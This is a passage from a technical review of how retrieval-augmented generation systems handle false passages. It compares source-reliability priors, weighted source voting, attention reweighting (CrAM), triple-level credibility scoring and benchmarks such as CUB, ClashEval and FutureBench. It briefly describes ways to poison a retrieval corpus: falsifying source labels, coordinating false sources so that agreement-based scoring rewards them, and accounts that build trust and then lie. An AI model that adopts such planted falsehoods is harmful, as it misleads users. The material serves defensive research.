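score = similarity × reliability prior

Each type of source has a fixed prior: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The researchers chose these values themselves rather than estimating them from data.

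Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, add the two quantities instead:

score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

The table applies both rules to two questions, using invented similarity scores and α = 0.3. The first two documents are candidates for the first question, and the others are candidates for the second.

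| Document | Similarity | Prior | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False AI-generated post | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Government guideline | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Correct forum post on the drug interaction | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Each of five journal articles that omit the interaction | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Multiplication works well on the first question, where the false post would have ranked first by similarity alone. On the second, the five articles take all five places, so the model never receives the post with the correct report. Rewording that post would not help, because even a perfect similarity of 1 would give it a score of only 0.40.

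Addition ranks the forum post high enough to keep, but it also ranks the false post just below the guideline, where it would probably reach the model. An operator choosing α is therefore deciding how many falsehoods to let through in order to keep true reports from low-rated sources.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested multiplication on ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately false. The share of on-topic documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of false documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from an average of 1.6 documents per question to 1.4. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

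This setting was favourable because every false document was labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. An attacker who falsifies that label can raise a document's prior from 0.30 to 0.95, and the researchers found such documents harder to suppress.

### Weighting a source's vote

In Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, sources vote as passages do in RobustRAG, but with unequal weights. Their method, RA-RAG, has the model answer separately from each source's three most relevant documents. A second model replaces answers that the documents do not support with "I don't know", and the software groups answers that mean the same thing. It then adds up the weights behind each group:

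weight = *N* × reliability − 1

Here *N* is the number of sources. A source that guessed at random among *N* possible answers would be right 1/*N* of the time and get a weight of zero.

One test question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no date. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two 2018 sources and 0.89 for the 2017 source. The resulting weights were 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 for 2018 and 4.34 for 2017, so the weighted vote chose 2017, the correct answer. An unweighted vote would have chosen 2018. Weighting can let one reliable source override two unreliable ones, which RobustRAG's counting does not allow.

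RA-RAG's weights still undervalue very reliable sources. Suppose that, among eight sources, three that are each right 60% of the time contradict one that is right 95% of the time. RA-RAG gives the three a total weight of 11.4 and the single source 6.6, so the three win. By Bayes' rule, though, the single source should outweigh even seven independent 60% sources, as in the RobustRAG example. With two possible answers, the correct weight for a source with reliability *r* is the logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*), which rises steeply as *r* approaches 1, whereas RA-RAG's weight rises linearly.

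To save computing, RA-RAG consults sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have provided an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. The patient forum would get a vote only if fewer than four better-rated sources had an answer. If no other source had one, RA-RAG would use the forum's answer, whether it came from the post about the drug interaction or the one about the useless cure.

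### Reducing the model's attention

CrAM, the method that Deng and colleagues developed, keeps every passage in the input and changes how much the model draws on it. A language model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights for how much every earlier token contributes to the next step. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them. CrAM changes only the heads that do most to carry a false claim into the answer, and finds them as follows:

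1. The model receives a question, several genuine articles and one false article. The software records the probability *P*₀ that the model gives to the false answer.
2. It removes one head's attention to the false article, leaves all the other heads unchanged, and records the new probability *P*₁.
3. The difference *P*₀ − *P*₁ is that head's influence. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.57, the influence is 0.03.
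4. The software averages this over a set of questions, 100 in the main experiments, and ranks the heads. A further 100 questions determine how many of the top heads to change.

When the model answers a new question, CrAM first rescales the credibility scores of the passages:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

In the chosen attention heads, the method multiplies the attention on each passage by that passage's rescaled score. It leaves the attention on the question and instructions unchanged, then divides all weights by their total so they add up to 1 again.

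Suppose a head's attention weights are 0.2 for the question, 0.5 for a false article with a score of 1, 0.2 for a genuine article with a score of 10, and 0.1 for a genuine article with a score of 7. The articles' rescaled scores are 0, 1 and 0.67. Multiplying each article's weight by its rescaled score, and leaving the question's weight unchanged, gives 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.067. Dividing these by their sum gives final weights of 0.43 for the question, 0 for the false article, and 0.43 and 0.14 for the genuine articles.

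The lowest-scoring passage always gets zero attention from these heads, however good it is. With scores of 8, 9 and 10, the passage that scored 8 gets none. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero, so an implementation needs a separate rule for that case. The forum post would get no attention from the chosen heads whenever it had the lowest score in the set, although the model could still draw on it through the other heads.

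### What CrAM gained over simply removing passages

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with four Wikipedia passages and one false article. The ideal scores were based on which article was actually false, while the estimated scores were GPT-3.5's ratings of each text. Deng and colleagues did not test removal with ideal scores. Because it would leave only the four Wikipedia passages, the table uses the accuracy they measured with those passages alone for this case.

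| Model and questions | No defence | Ideal scores, removal | Ideal scores, CrAM | Estimated scores, in the prompt | Estimated scores, removal | Estimated scores, CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B, NQ | 10.5 | 27.6 | 29.1 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, TriviaQA | 25.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, NQ | 11.9 | 28.9 | 33.6 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 28.0 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 20.5 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
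| Llama 3 8B, NQ | 16.0 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 36.8 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

CrAM and removal both undid most of the damage in every row. With ideal scores, CrAM did better than removal on NQ and no better on TriviaQA. Its lead on NQ came largely from a flaw in the test. The false articles often named the right answer in order to deny it, as in "not Roentgen, but Einstein", and a model that still read the article could pick up the answer. When the researchers replaced those mentions with "xxx", CrAM's lead on NQ shrank to 1.0 and 0.7 points for the two Llama models, and Qwen did 1.7 points worse with CrAM than with removal. If software can identify exactly which passage is false, deleting it works about as well as CrAM and is much simpler.

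Keeping the passage should help more when the scores are wrong, and CrAM beat removing passages in all six comparisons with estimated scores, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the consistent advantage is more convincing than any single gap.

When CrAM changed all the attention heads instead of a chosen subset, Llama 3's accuracy on NQ with ideal scores fell from 36.9% to 22.4%. The method needs access to a model's internal attention weights, which commercial services do not normally provide. Deng and colleagues report a set-up time of under 43 minutes on one graphics card, but that assumes ranking the heads with ten questions. The main experiments used 100, which would take over three hours at the reported two minutes per question.

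*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared removing low-scoring documents with CrAM, using Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of questions that need facts from several documents. With estimated scores, removal gave more exactly correct answers in seven of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The questions came with 10 or 20 documents, while Deng and colleagues had used five. CrAM reduces attention to every document that scores below the maximum, so it may have weakened the influence of genuine documents that contained a fact needed for the answer, whereas a filter leaves attention to all documents above its threshold unchanged.

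### Where the scores come from

In the CrAM experiments, GPT-3.5 was prompted to score each text from its internal knowledge, with no information about the publisher, so the scores did not really rate sources. Deng and colleagues compared the scores of false and genuine texts and found an area under the curve of 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen false text would score below a randomly chosen genuine one about 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 would give a low score to a true report of something that happened after its training, so this kind of score works worst on corrections.

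ReliableRAG applies the same idea to smaller pieces. A language model breaks each document into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Einstein, won, the Nobel Prize in Physics". A second model checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is right, then gives the triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. The software adds a weighted relevance score to the credibility score and keeps the triples with the highest totals. A model then builds several chains from these triples, adding one at a time until a chain contains enough information to answer the question. One false sentence doesn't have to rule out a whole document, because the document's other triples keep their own scores.

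The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B with one false document. ReliableRAG has two versions, and its figures are for the one that did better with estimated scores.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| CrAM, estimated scores | 33.4 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Removal, estimated scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
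| ReliableRAG, estimated scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

ReliableRAG gained 2 to 7 points over removing low-scoring sources when both methods used estimated scores, but perfect scores would have added another 10 to 16 points. The quality of the scores therefore mattered more here than how they were used.

RA-RAG scores each source by how well its answers agree with those of other sources, so nobody has to check any facts. Before deployment, the software asks every source a set of questions (200 in the main experiments). All sources start with equal weight, and a vote decides the answer to each question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the vote, excluding questions it couldn't answer. The software then recalculates the weights and repeats the vote until the weights stabilize.

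Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the rest right 10% of the time. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions as a percentage:

| Bad sources among nine | Ordinary RAG | Unweighted vote | RA-RAG | Vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
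| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. The way the bad sources gave false answers explains how a method based on agreement could do so well with so few good sources.

### When agreement defines reliability

Each bad source picked its false answer independently from a list of nine, so when two of them gave false answers to the same question, they agreed only one time in nine. Each source had relevant documents for only 60% of the questions. With seven bad sources, an average question drew about 3.9 false answers, or about 0.4 votes for each of the nine possibilities. The true answer averaged 1.5 votes, because the two good sources usually agreed and the bad ones were occasionally right. On a single question, a false answer could still win or tie by chance, and the unweighted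 vote was right only about a third of the time. Over 200 questions, however, the good sources would match the winning answer more often than the bad ones, which lets the method distinguish them.

In practice, false sources tend to agree, because outlets copy one another and attackers repeat the claim they want people to believe. If five of nine sources tell the same false story on every question and the other four tell the truth, the first vote is 5 to 4 for the falsehood. The method then gives each of the five an estimated reliability of 1 and a weight of 9 × 1 − 1 = 8. It gives each of the other four a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, so their votes count against the true answer. The second vote is 40 to −4 for the falsehood, and further rounds change nothing.

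To break this circle, an operator needs evidence from outside it. A set of questions with independently checked answers would expose the five sources, and grouping copies before the vote would stop one story from counting five times. Neither would catch a source that answers honestly until it has a high score and then lies. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked account could spread falsehoods before the estimates are next updated, and suggest updating them continuously.

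They also tested the method on three real sources, using GPT-4o-mini to check claims against the top 20 Google News results. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing each source's more common verdict.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Accuracy of verdicts | Always choosing the common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
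| Politician B | 104 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| Breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The politicians' claims had been widely covered, and the search results may have included published fact-checks. If so, the test would measure the method's ability to find existing verdicts more than its use of agreement. The news account posted recent stories that few others had confirmed. The method underestimated the account's reliability and did only about 6 points better than assuming every post was true. A source that is often first to report correct news, like the forum in the drug interaction example, is therefore likely to get a lower score than it deserves.

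### Scores from user feedback

Lu and colleagues get their outside evidence from users, who say after each answer whether it was right. Each source that contributed then gains or loses points in proportion to how much its document influenced the answer. If the model ignored the documents, the reliability scores stay the same. In simulations with six sources, some containing altered Wikipedia text, performance was 10.7% higher than in a system without source scores.

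People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so their feedback may be wrong. A user who believes a popular myth can mark a true answer as false and lower the score of the source that corrected the myth.

The score is also a running total, not a rate. If every document counts for one point, a source that was right 600 times and wrong 400 times has 200 points, while one that was right 95 times and wrong 5 times has only 90. The first source ranks higher although its error rate is eight times as high.

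A low score can also prevent a source from getting a higher one. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried updating their priors after each question, using the known right answers as feedback. Government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, but blogs and user posts kept their starting values because, as the researchers explain, none of their documents had reached the top five. The patient forum's score would not rise even if its posts were right, since they would never reach an answer that anyone rated.

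### Keeping a passage with a label or discarding it

All these methods leave the judgement of sources to software. Pan and colleagues argued that the model should weigh labelled passages instead, since labels are imprecise and a filter may discard useful information. To support this, they removed the passages with low credibility labels and gave the rest to several ordinary models. On six datasets, these models did worse than CAG-7B, which had received the credibility training and was given all the passages with their labels.

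In this comparison, CAG-7B had more passages and had also learned from thousands of examples how to answer this kind of question. Its advantage might have been just as large with only the filtered passages. Measuring the benefit of keeping the low-labelled passages would require testing the same trained model with and without them, which this comparison does not do.

Their reasoning is still plausible, because the retriever must sometimes have given a low label to a necessary passage, which a filter would have deleted.

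For models without the training, however, the evidence favors filtering. Deng and colleagues tested the same models with the same estimated scores, either included in the prompt or used to filter sources, and filtering did better in all six comparisons. The gap was 34 points for Llama 2 on TriviaQA but 8 for Llama 3, so newer models may need the filter less.

Jiang and colleagues got almost equal results for the two approaches, but six of the nine pairs of results are identical to two decimal places on both accuracy measures. Two different inputs are unlikely to produce so many identical results, so the equality is probably an artefact of how they ran one of the methods.

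None of these experiments includes a model from 2025 or 2026, and none separately measures results for true passages with low scores, where keeping a passage should help most. A capable model could notice that the forum post names two specific drugs, cites a hospital's warning and doesn't contradict the journal articles, which merely omit the interaction. A source score is the same for every post on the forum, so it can't reflect these details. But an operator can test a filter separately from the model, and persuasive text can't change a fixed source score.

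### Who can inspect, update and contest a score

A publisher with a low score may want to know why and have it corrected. How far that is possible depends on where the judgement takes place:

| Basis of the judgement | Who can inspect it | Who can update it | What a source could contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior for each source type | Anyone who can see the operator's table | The operator, by changing a number | Its classification, but not with its own record |
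| Agreement with other sources | The operator, question by question | The operator, by repeating the estimate | The majority's answer to a particular question |
| Another model's rating of the text | The operator, who can save any analysis the rater writes | The operator, with a new prompt or rater | A specific error in the analysis |
| User feedback on a public ledger | Anyone | Users, through their ratings | A recorded update, though the design relies on later ratings to offset it |
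| The answering model's own judgement | Nobody directly, though outsiders can test it by swapping labels | The developer by retraining, or the operator by changing the prompt | Only the pattern of answers |

The ledger in Lu and colleagues' system is a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single party can alter it. The ledger lists each change to a score with the reason for it. An administrator therefore cannot secretly favour one source, but the ledger cannot show whether the user who caused a change was honest or right.

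CrAM splits the judgement of credibility between software, which supplies a score, and the model. An operator can read and correct the score, but how the remaining attention heads use a passage is as hard to inspect as any other part of the model.

Tran and colleagues describe another group of defences that work backwards from a bad answer to the sources responsible for it. These can find a false passage that reached the model. They help less when a filter has removed a publisher's true report, because the answer contains no trace of it. To catch such errors, the operator would have to log discarded passages and check a sample of them against what later turned out to be true.

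## Comparing the methods on the same tests: CUB and ClashEval

Most of these methods' developers chose their own test data, so the results are hard to compare. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques on the same questions and passages with up to 11 language models. However, its main score counts repeating a false passage as a success, so a high score is not evidence that a technique helps a model discount falsehoods.

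### What CUB tests

Every question in CUB comes with a single passage. A gold passage supports the right answer, a conflicting passage usually supports a different one, and an irrelevant passage supports none. The questions come from three datasets:

- CounterFact has one-sentence facts that most of the models know. A conflicting passage might say that the band The White Stripes originated in Bristol instead of Detroit.
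- Natural Questions (NQ) has passages from Wikipedia. For the conflicting ones, the researchers replaced the right answer with a false one, usually written by a language model.
- DRUID has real claims and web evidence from fact-checking. The model answers "True", "False" or "None".

The models range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The table describes the techniques, with the researchers' own ratings of cost:

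| Technique | How it works | Set-up cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on examples like those of KAFT | High | Low |
| Prompting | Uses the best of about a dozen prompts | Low | Low |
| Multi-agent | Has the model judge whether the passage is relevant and whether its answer follows the passage | None | High |
| PH3 +context | Switches off attention heads that carry parametric knowledge | High | Low |
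| PH3 +memory | Switches off attention heads that carry the passage's content | High | Low |
| COIECD | Adjusts next-token probabilities to favour the passage when it detects a conflict | Medium | Medium |
| ACD | Mixes the next-token probabilities with and without the passage, depending on the model's uncertainty | None | Medium |

### What counts as correct

A model scores 1 on a gold or conflicting passage if it gives the answer that the passage supports. It scores 1 on an irrelevant passage if it repeats the answer it gave without a passage, even if that answer was wrong. Like KAFT, this scoring ranks relevant passages above the model's own answer, and that answer above irrelevant passages. CUB's fine-tuned models also learned to follow counterfactual passages, which made up about 6% of their training examples.

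The false passages again stand in for updated facts, so on CounterFact and NQ the score for conflicting passages measures a model's willingness to be corrected but is also its false-adoption rate. An appendix gives accuracy on the true answers, which makes it possible to compare the two. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct:

| Technique | NQ, gold: right answer | NQ, conflicting: follows passage | NQ, irrelevant: keeps own answer | CounterFact, conflicting: follows passage | CounterFact, conflicting: right answer |
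|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| Prompting | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 | 98.6 | 1.9 |
| Multi-agent | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 | 11.6 | 85.5 |
| PH3 +context | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 | 84.0 | 12.5 |
| PH3 +memory | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 27.6 | 50.9 |
| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 | 9.1 | 75.0 |
| ACD | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 11.5 | 85.1 |

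On conflicting CounterFact passages, prompting got the highest CUB score of any technique but the lowest accuracy. It similarly raised the share of false facts that GPT-4.1 followed from 25.7% to 95.6%, and reduced the model's accuracy from 72.7% to 4.4%. The researchers had chosen the prompts that maximized CUB's score on a validation set, which favoured prompts that made models repeat false facts.

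The multi-agent technique protected Qwen from false facts because Qwen did the relevance check wrong. It should have accepted these facts as relevant, since they answered the question, but it classed 89% of them as irrelevant. Hagström and colleagues found that models' explanations often gave a passage's being wrong as the reason it was irrelevant, even though the instructions were to ignore prior knowledge. GPT-4.1 did the check more accurately, accepting 82% of the false facts as relevant. As a result, the technique cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on these questions from 72.7% to 35.4%.

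The choice of score also affects comparisons between models. Hagström and colleagues describe larger models as generally doing worse on CounterFact, because they keep answering from their training instead of the passage. But GPT-4.1 mini followed only 2.6% of the false facts and gave the true answer in 95.3% of cases. Command A, a model specialized for RAG, followed all of the false facts and never gave the true answer, although it answered correctly for 90.6% of the facts when asked without a passage.

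On NQ and DRUID, no technique was best for every type of passage. Compared with using no technique, and averaged over the models, PH3 +context did better on conflicting passages and worse on irrelevant ones, while ACD did the opposite. The multi-agent technique helped most clearly with irrelevant passages. Over all three types, the average gain of each technique was close to zero. Fine-tuning improved accuracy with gold NQ passages for all five base models but reduced it for all three instruction-tuned Qwen models.

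Scores in DRUID's "conflicting" category need to be read differently, because in about 84% of these cases the evidence was insufficient to settle the claim. CUB therefore gives the answer "None" a score of 1 in those cases, while the accuracy figures penalize it. DRUID's test set also has only 17 irrelevant passages, so one answer changes the score on them by almost six points.

CUB does not separate gold passages that correct a model from those that confirm what it already knew, so it does not measure how often models accept corrections. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes this distinction. The benchmark first records which facts each model knows, then builds separate tests of whether the model corrects its wrong answers, resists false passages, and keeps its right answers when the passage agrees with them.

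### ClashEval's two errors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) scored answers against the truth and measured how often a model adopted a false passage when its own answer was right, and how often it kept a wrong answer when the passage was right. GPT-4o wrote more than 1,200 questions from real pages about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model answered without a passage, then with the original text, and then with altered versions of it.

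The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. The researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names, so the tennis player Sandy Gumulya became "Sandra Gumulya" or "Sandy Bubbleyumya". The table gives their results for six models, all from 2024 or earlier. In the remaining cases, the models gave some other answer.

| Model | False answers adopted | Corrections accepted | Own wrong answers kept |
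|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

(The paper's headline scores for the two errors are half as large, apparently because they divide each error by the number of cases of both kinds.)

Claude Opus adopted about half as many false answers as GPT-4o but accepted just as many corrections. It was therefore better at telling false answers from corrections, not just less willing to change its answer.

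One clue was the plausibility of the passage's answer. All the models tested for this followed a passage less often when its answer was further from the truth. Judging by plausibility thus catches large errors but misses small ones. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. The model adopted the passage's answer when it was the correct 30 mg or an incorrect 45 mg, but not when it was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

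The models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answer. A probability 10 percentage points higher went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used these probabilities to choose between the answers given with and without the passage. Comparing the raw probabilities favours the passage, because models are nearly always confident when they have one, so the researchers compared percentiles, which show how high each probability is among answers of the same kind.

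This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicts from 61.5% to 75.4%. In the table's terms, its false-adoption rate fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its own wrong answers that it kept rose from 4% to 17%. Replacing answers at random until the model kept the same share of wrong answers gave only 57.5% accuracy, so confidence did help identify the right answer. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

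Adding four related documents to the prompt also made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt false information, but less likely to accept corrections. GPT-4o's false-adoption rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its correction-acceptance rate fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. The tradeoff was worse for Claude Opus, whose false-adoption rate fell by 5 points and correction-acceptance rate by 12.

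### Two-sided tests of newer models

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) ran a two-sided test on six models, including GPT-5.1 and o4-mini from 2025. The test used 3,629 questions about dated events, each with a true passage, a false passage and one with too little information. A baseline prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed when the two conflicted. The Verify prompt told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or abstain.

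The table gives percentages for events before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs, with the baseline first and Verify second:

| Model and events | False answers adopted | Right answers with a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before cutoff | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.3 → 62.5 |
| o4-mini, before cutoff | 33.9 → 87.0 | 85.8 → 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, before cutoff | 79.9 → 86.8 | 77.4 → 55.9 |
| GPT-5.1, after cutoff | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
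| o4-mini, after cutoff | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, after cutoff | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |

For events before the cutoff, asking for a check made both results worse. Under the baseline, GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly whether it was given the true or the false passage. With Verify, on 186 of those questions, it adopted the false answer when given the false passage and abstained when given the true one.

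The harm came mainly from telling the models to put the passage first. In a further test on 902 recent questions, that instruction without a check increased false adoption, and switching from it to Verify reduced it in all five models. Another prompt warned about misleading passages and told the models to put their own knowledge first. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the answers about older events that Verify had displaced, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point. Putting the model's knowledge first suits questions on which that knowledge is good.

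Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions from after the cutoff. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 accepted false answers more often (92.0% of cases) than true ones (86.9%). The passages offered few clues about which answers were true, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote them all in the same news style and at similar lengths.

### How the share of false passages changes the ranking

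Even a two-sided test doesn't settle which method to use, because the ranking depends on how many passages are false, as it did for the invented copying and selective models at the start. Suppose one method mostly follows passages and another relies more on parametric knowledge. If *f* is the share of false passages, then:

accuracy = (1 − *f*) × accuracy with true passages + *f* × accuracy with false passages

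All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented method | Accuracy, true passages | Accuracy, false passages | Accuracy, 5% false | Accuracy, 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows passages | 95% | 20% | 91.3% | 57.5% |
| Relies on memory | 85% | 65% | 84.0% | 75.0% |

The first method is 10 points more accurate than the second with true passages and 45 points less accurate with false ones. Overall, the first is therefore about 7 points more accurate when 5% of passages are false, and the second is 17.5 points more accurate when half are. They are equally accurate when *f*, the share of passages that are false, is 10 ÷ (10 + 45), or about 18%.

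The same calculation works with CUB's accuracy figures. On NQ, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct scored 81.4% with gold passages and 28.6% with conflicting ones. With ACD, it scored 80.1% and 35.3%. If no passages were irrelevant, ACD would be more accurate overall once about 16% of them were false. The estimate is rough because the 1.3-point loss with gold passages could be due to chance.

*Don't Pick a Winner* compares thirteen existing methods on the same questions, supplying either right or wrong facts from a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). Each method's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG scored 40 and −8. On these figures, it would overtake those methods once the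 share of wrong facts reached somewhere between 27% and 40%.

AdaCAD, a version of context-aware decoding, amplifies the supplied facts more when they change the model's predictions more. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average amplification was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so the size of the change did not indicate whether to believe the model's own answer or the supplied facts. On questions the model could answer alone, wrong facts led to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

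The paper's own system asks the operator to state π, the share of supplied contexts expected to be right. It records what the model knows before the model answers, and a small classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The classifier was trained with π at 0.25, so the system adjusts answers that come from the context:

new odds = old odds × [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 ÷ 0.75]

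Suppose the classifier gives such an answer a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5. If the operator expects 75% of contexts to be right, the odds rise to 13.5 and the probability to 0.93. If the operator expects 10% to be right, the odds fall to 0.5 and the probability to 0.33. The system abstains if no answer has a probability above 0.5.

With Qwen and the correct value of π, this system beat the best existing method by 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were right and by 21 when half were. The advantage disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100%, where following the context is the best policy. The advantage also depends on the model having useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, where the model was wrong 60% of the time without help, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

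A test on ClashEval shows that the share of altered documents in a benchmark can change which method scores higher. In this test, 89% of the documents had been altered. With Llama, the new system scored −29.1, while GenRead, a method that ignores the document, scored −9.5 and abstained on 62% of questions. On the unaltered documents alone, GenRead scored 53.9 points lower than the new system.
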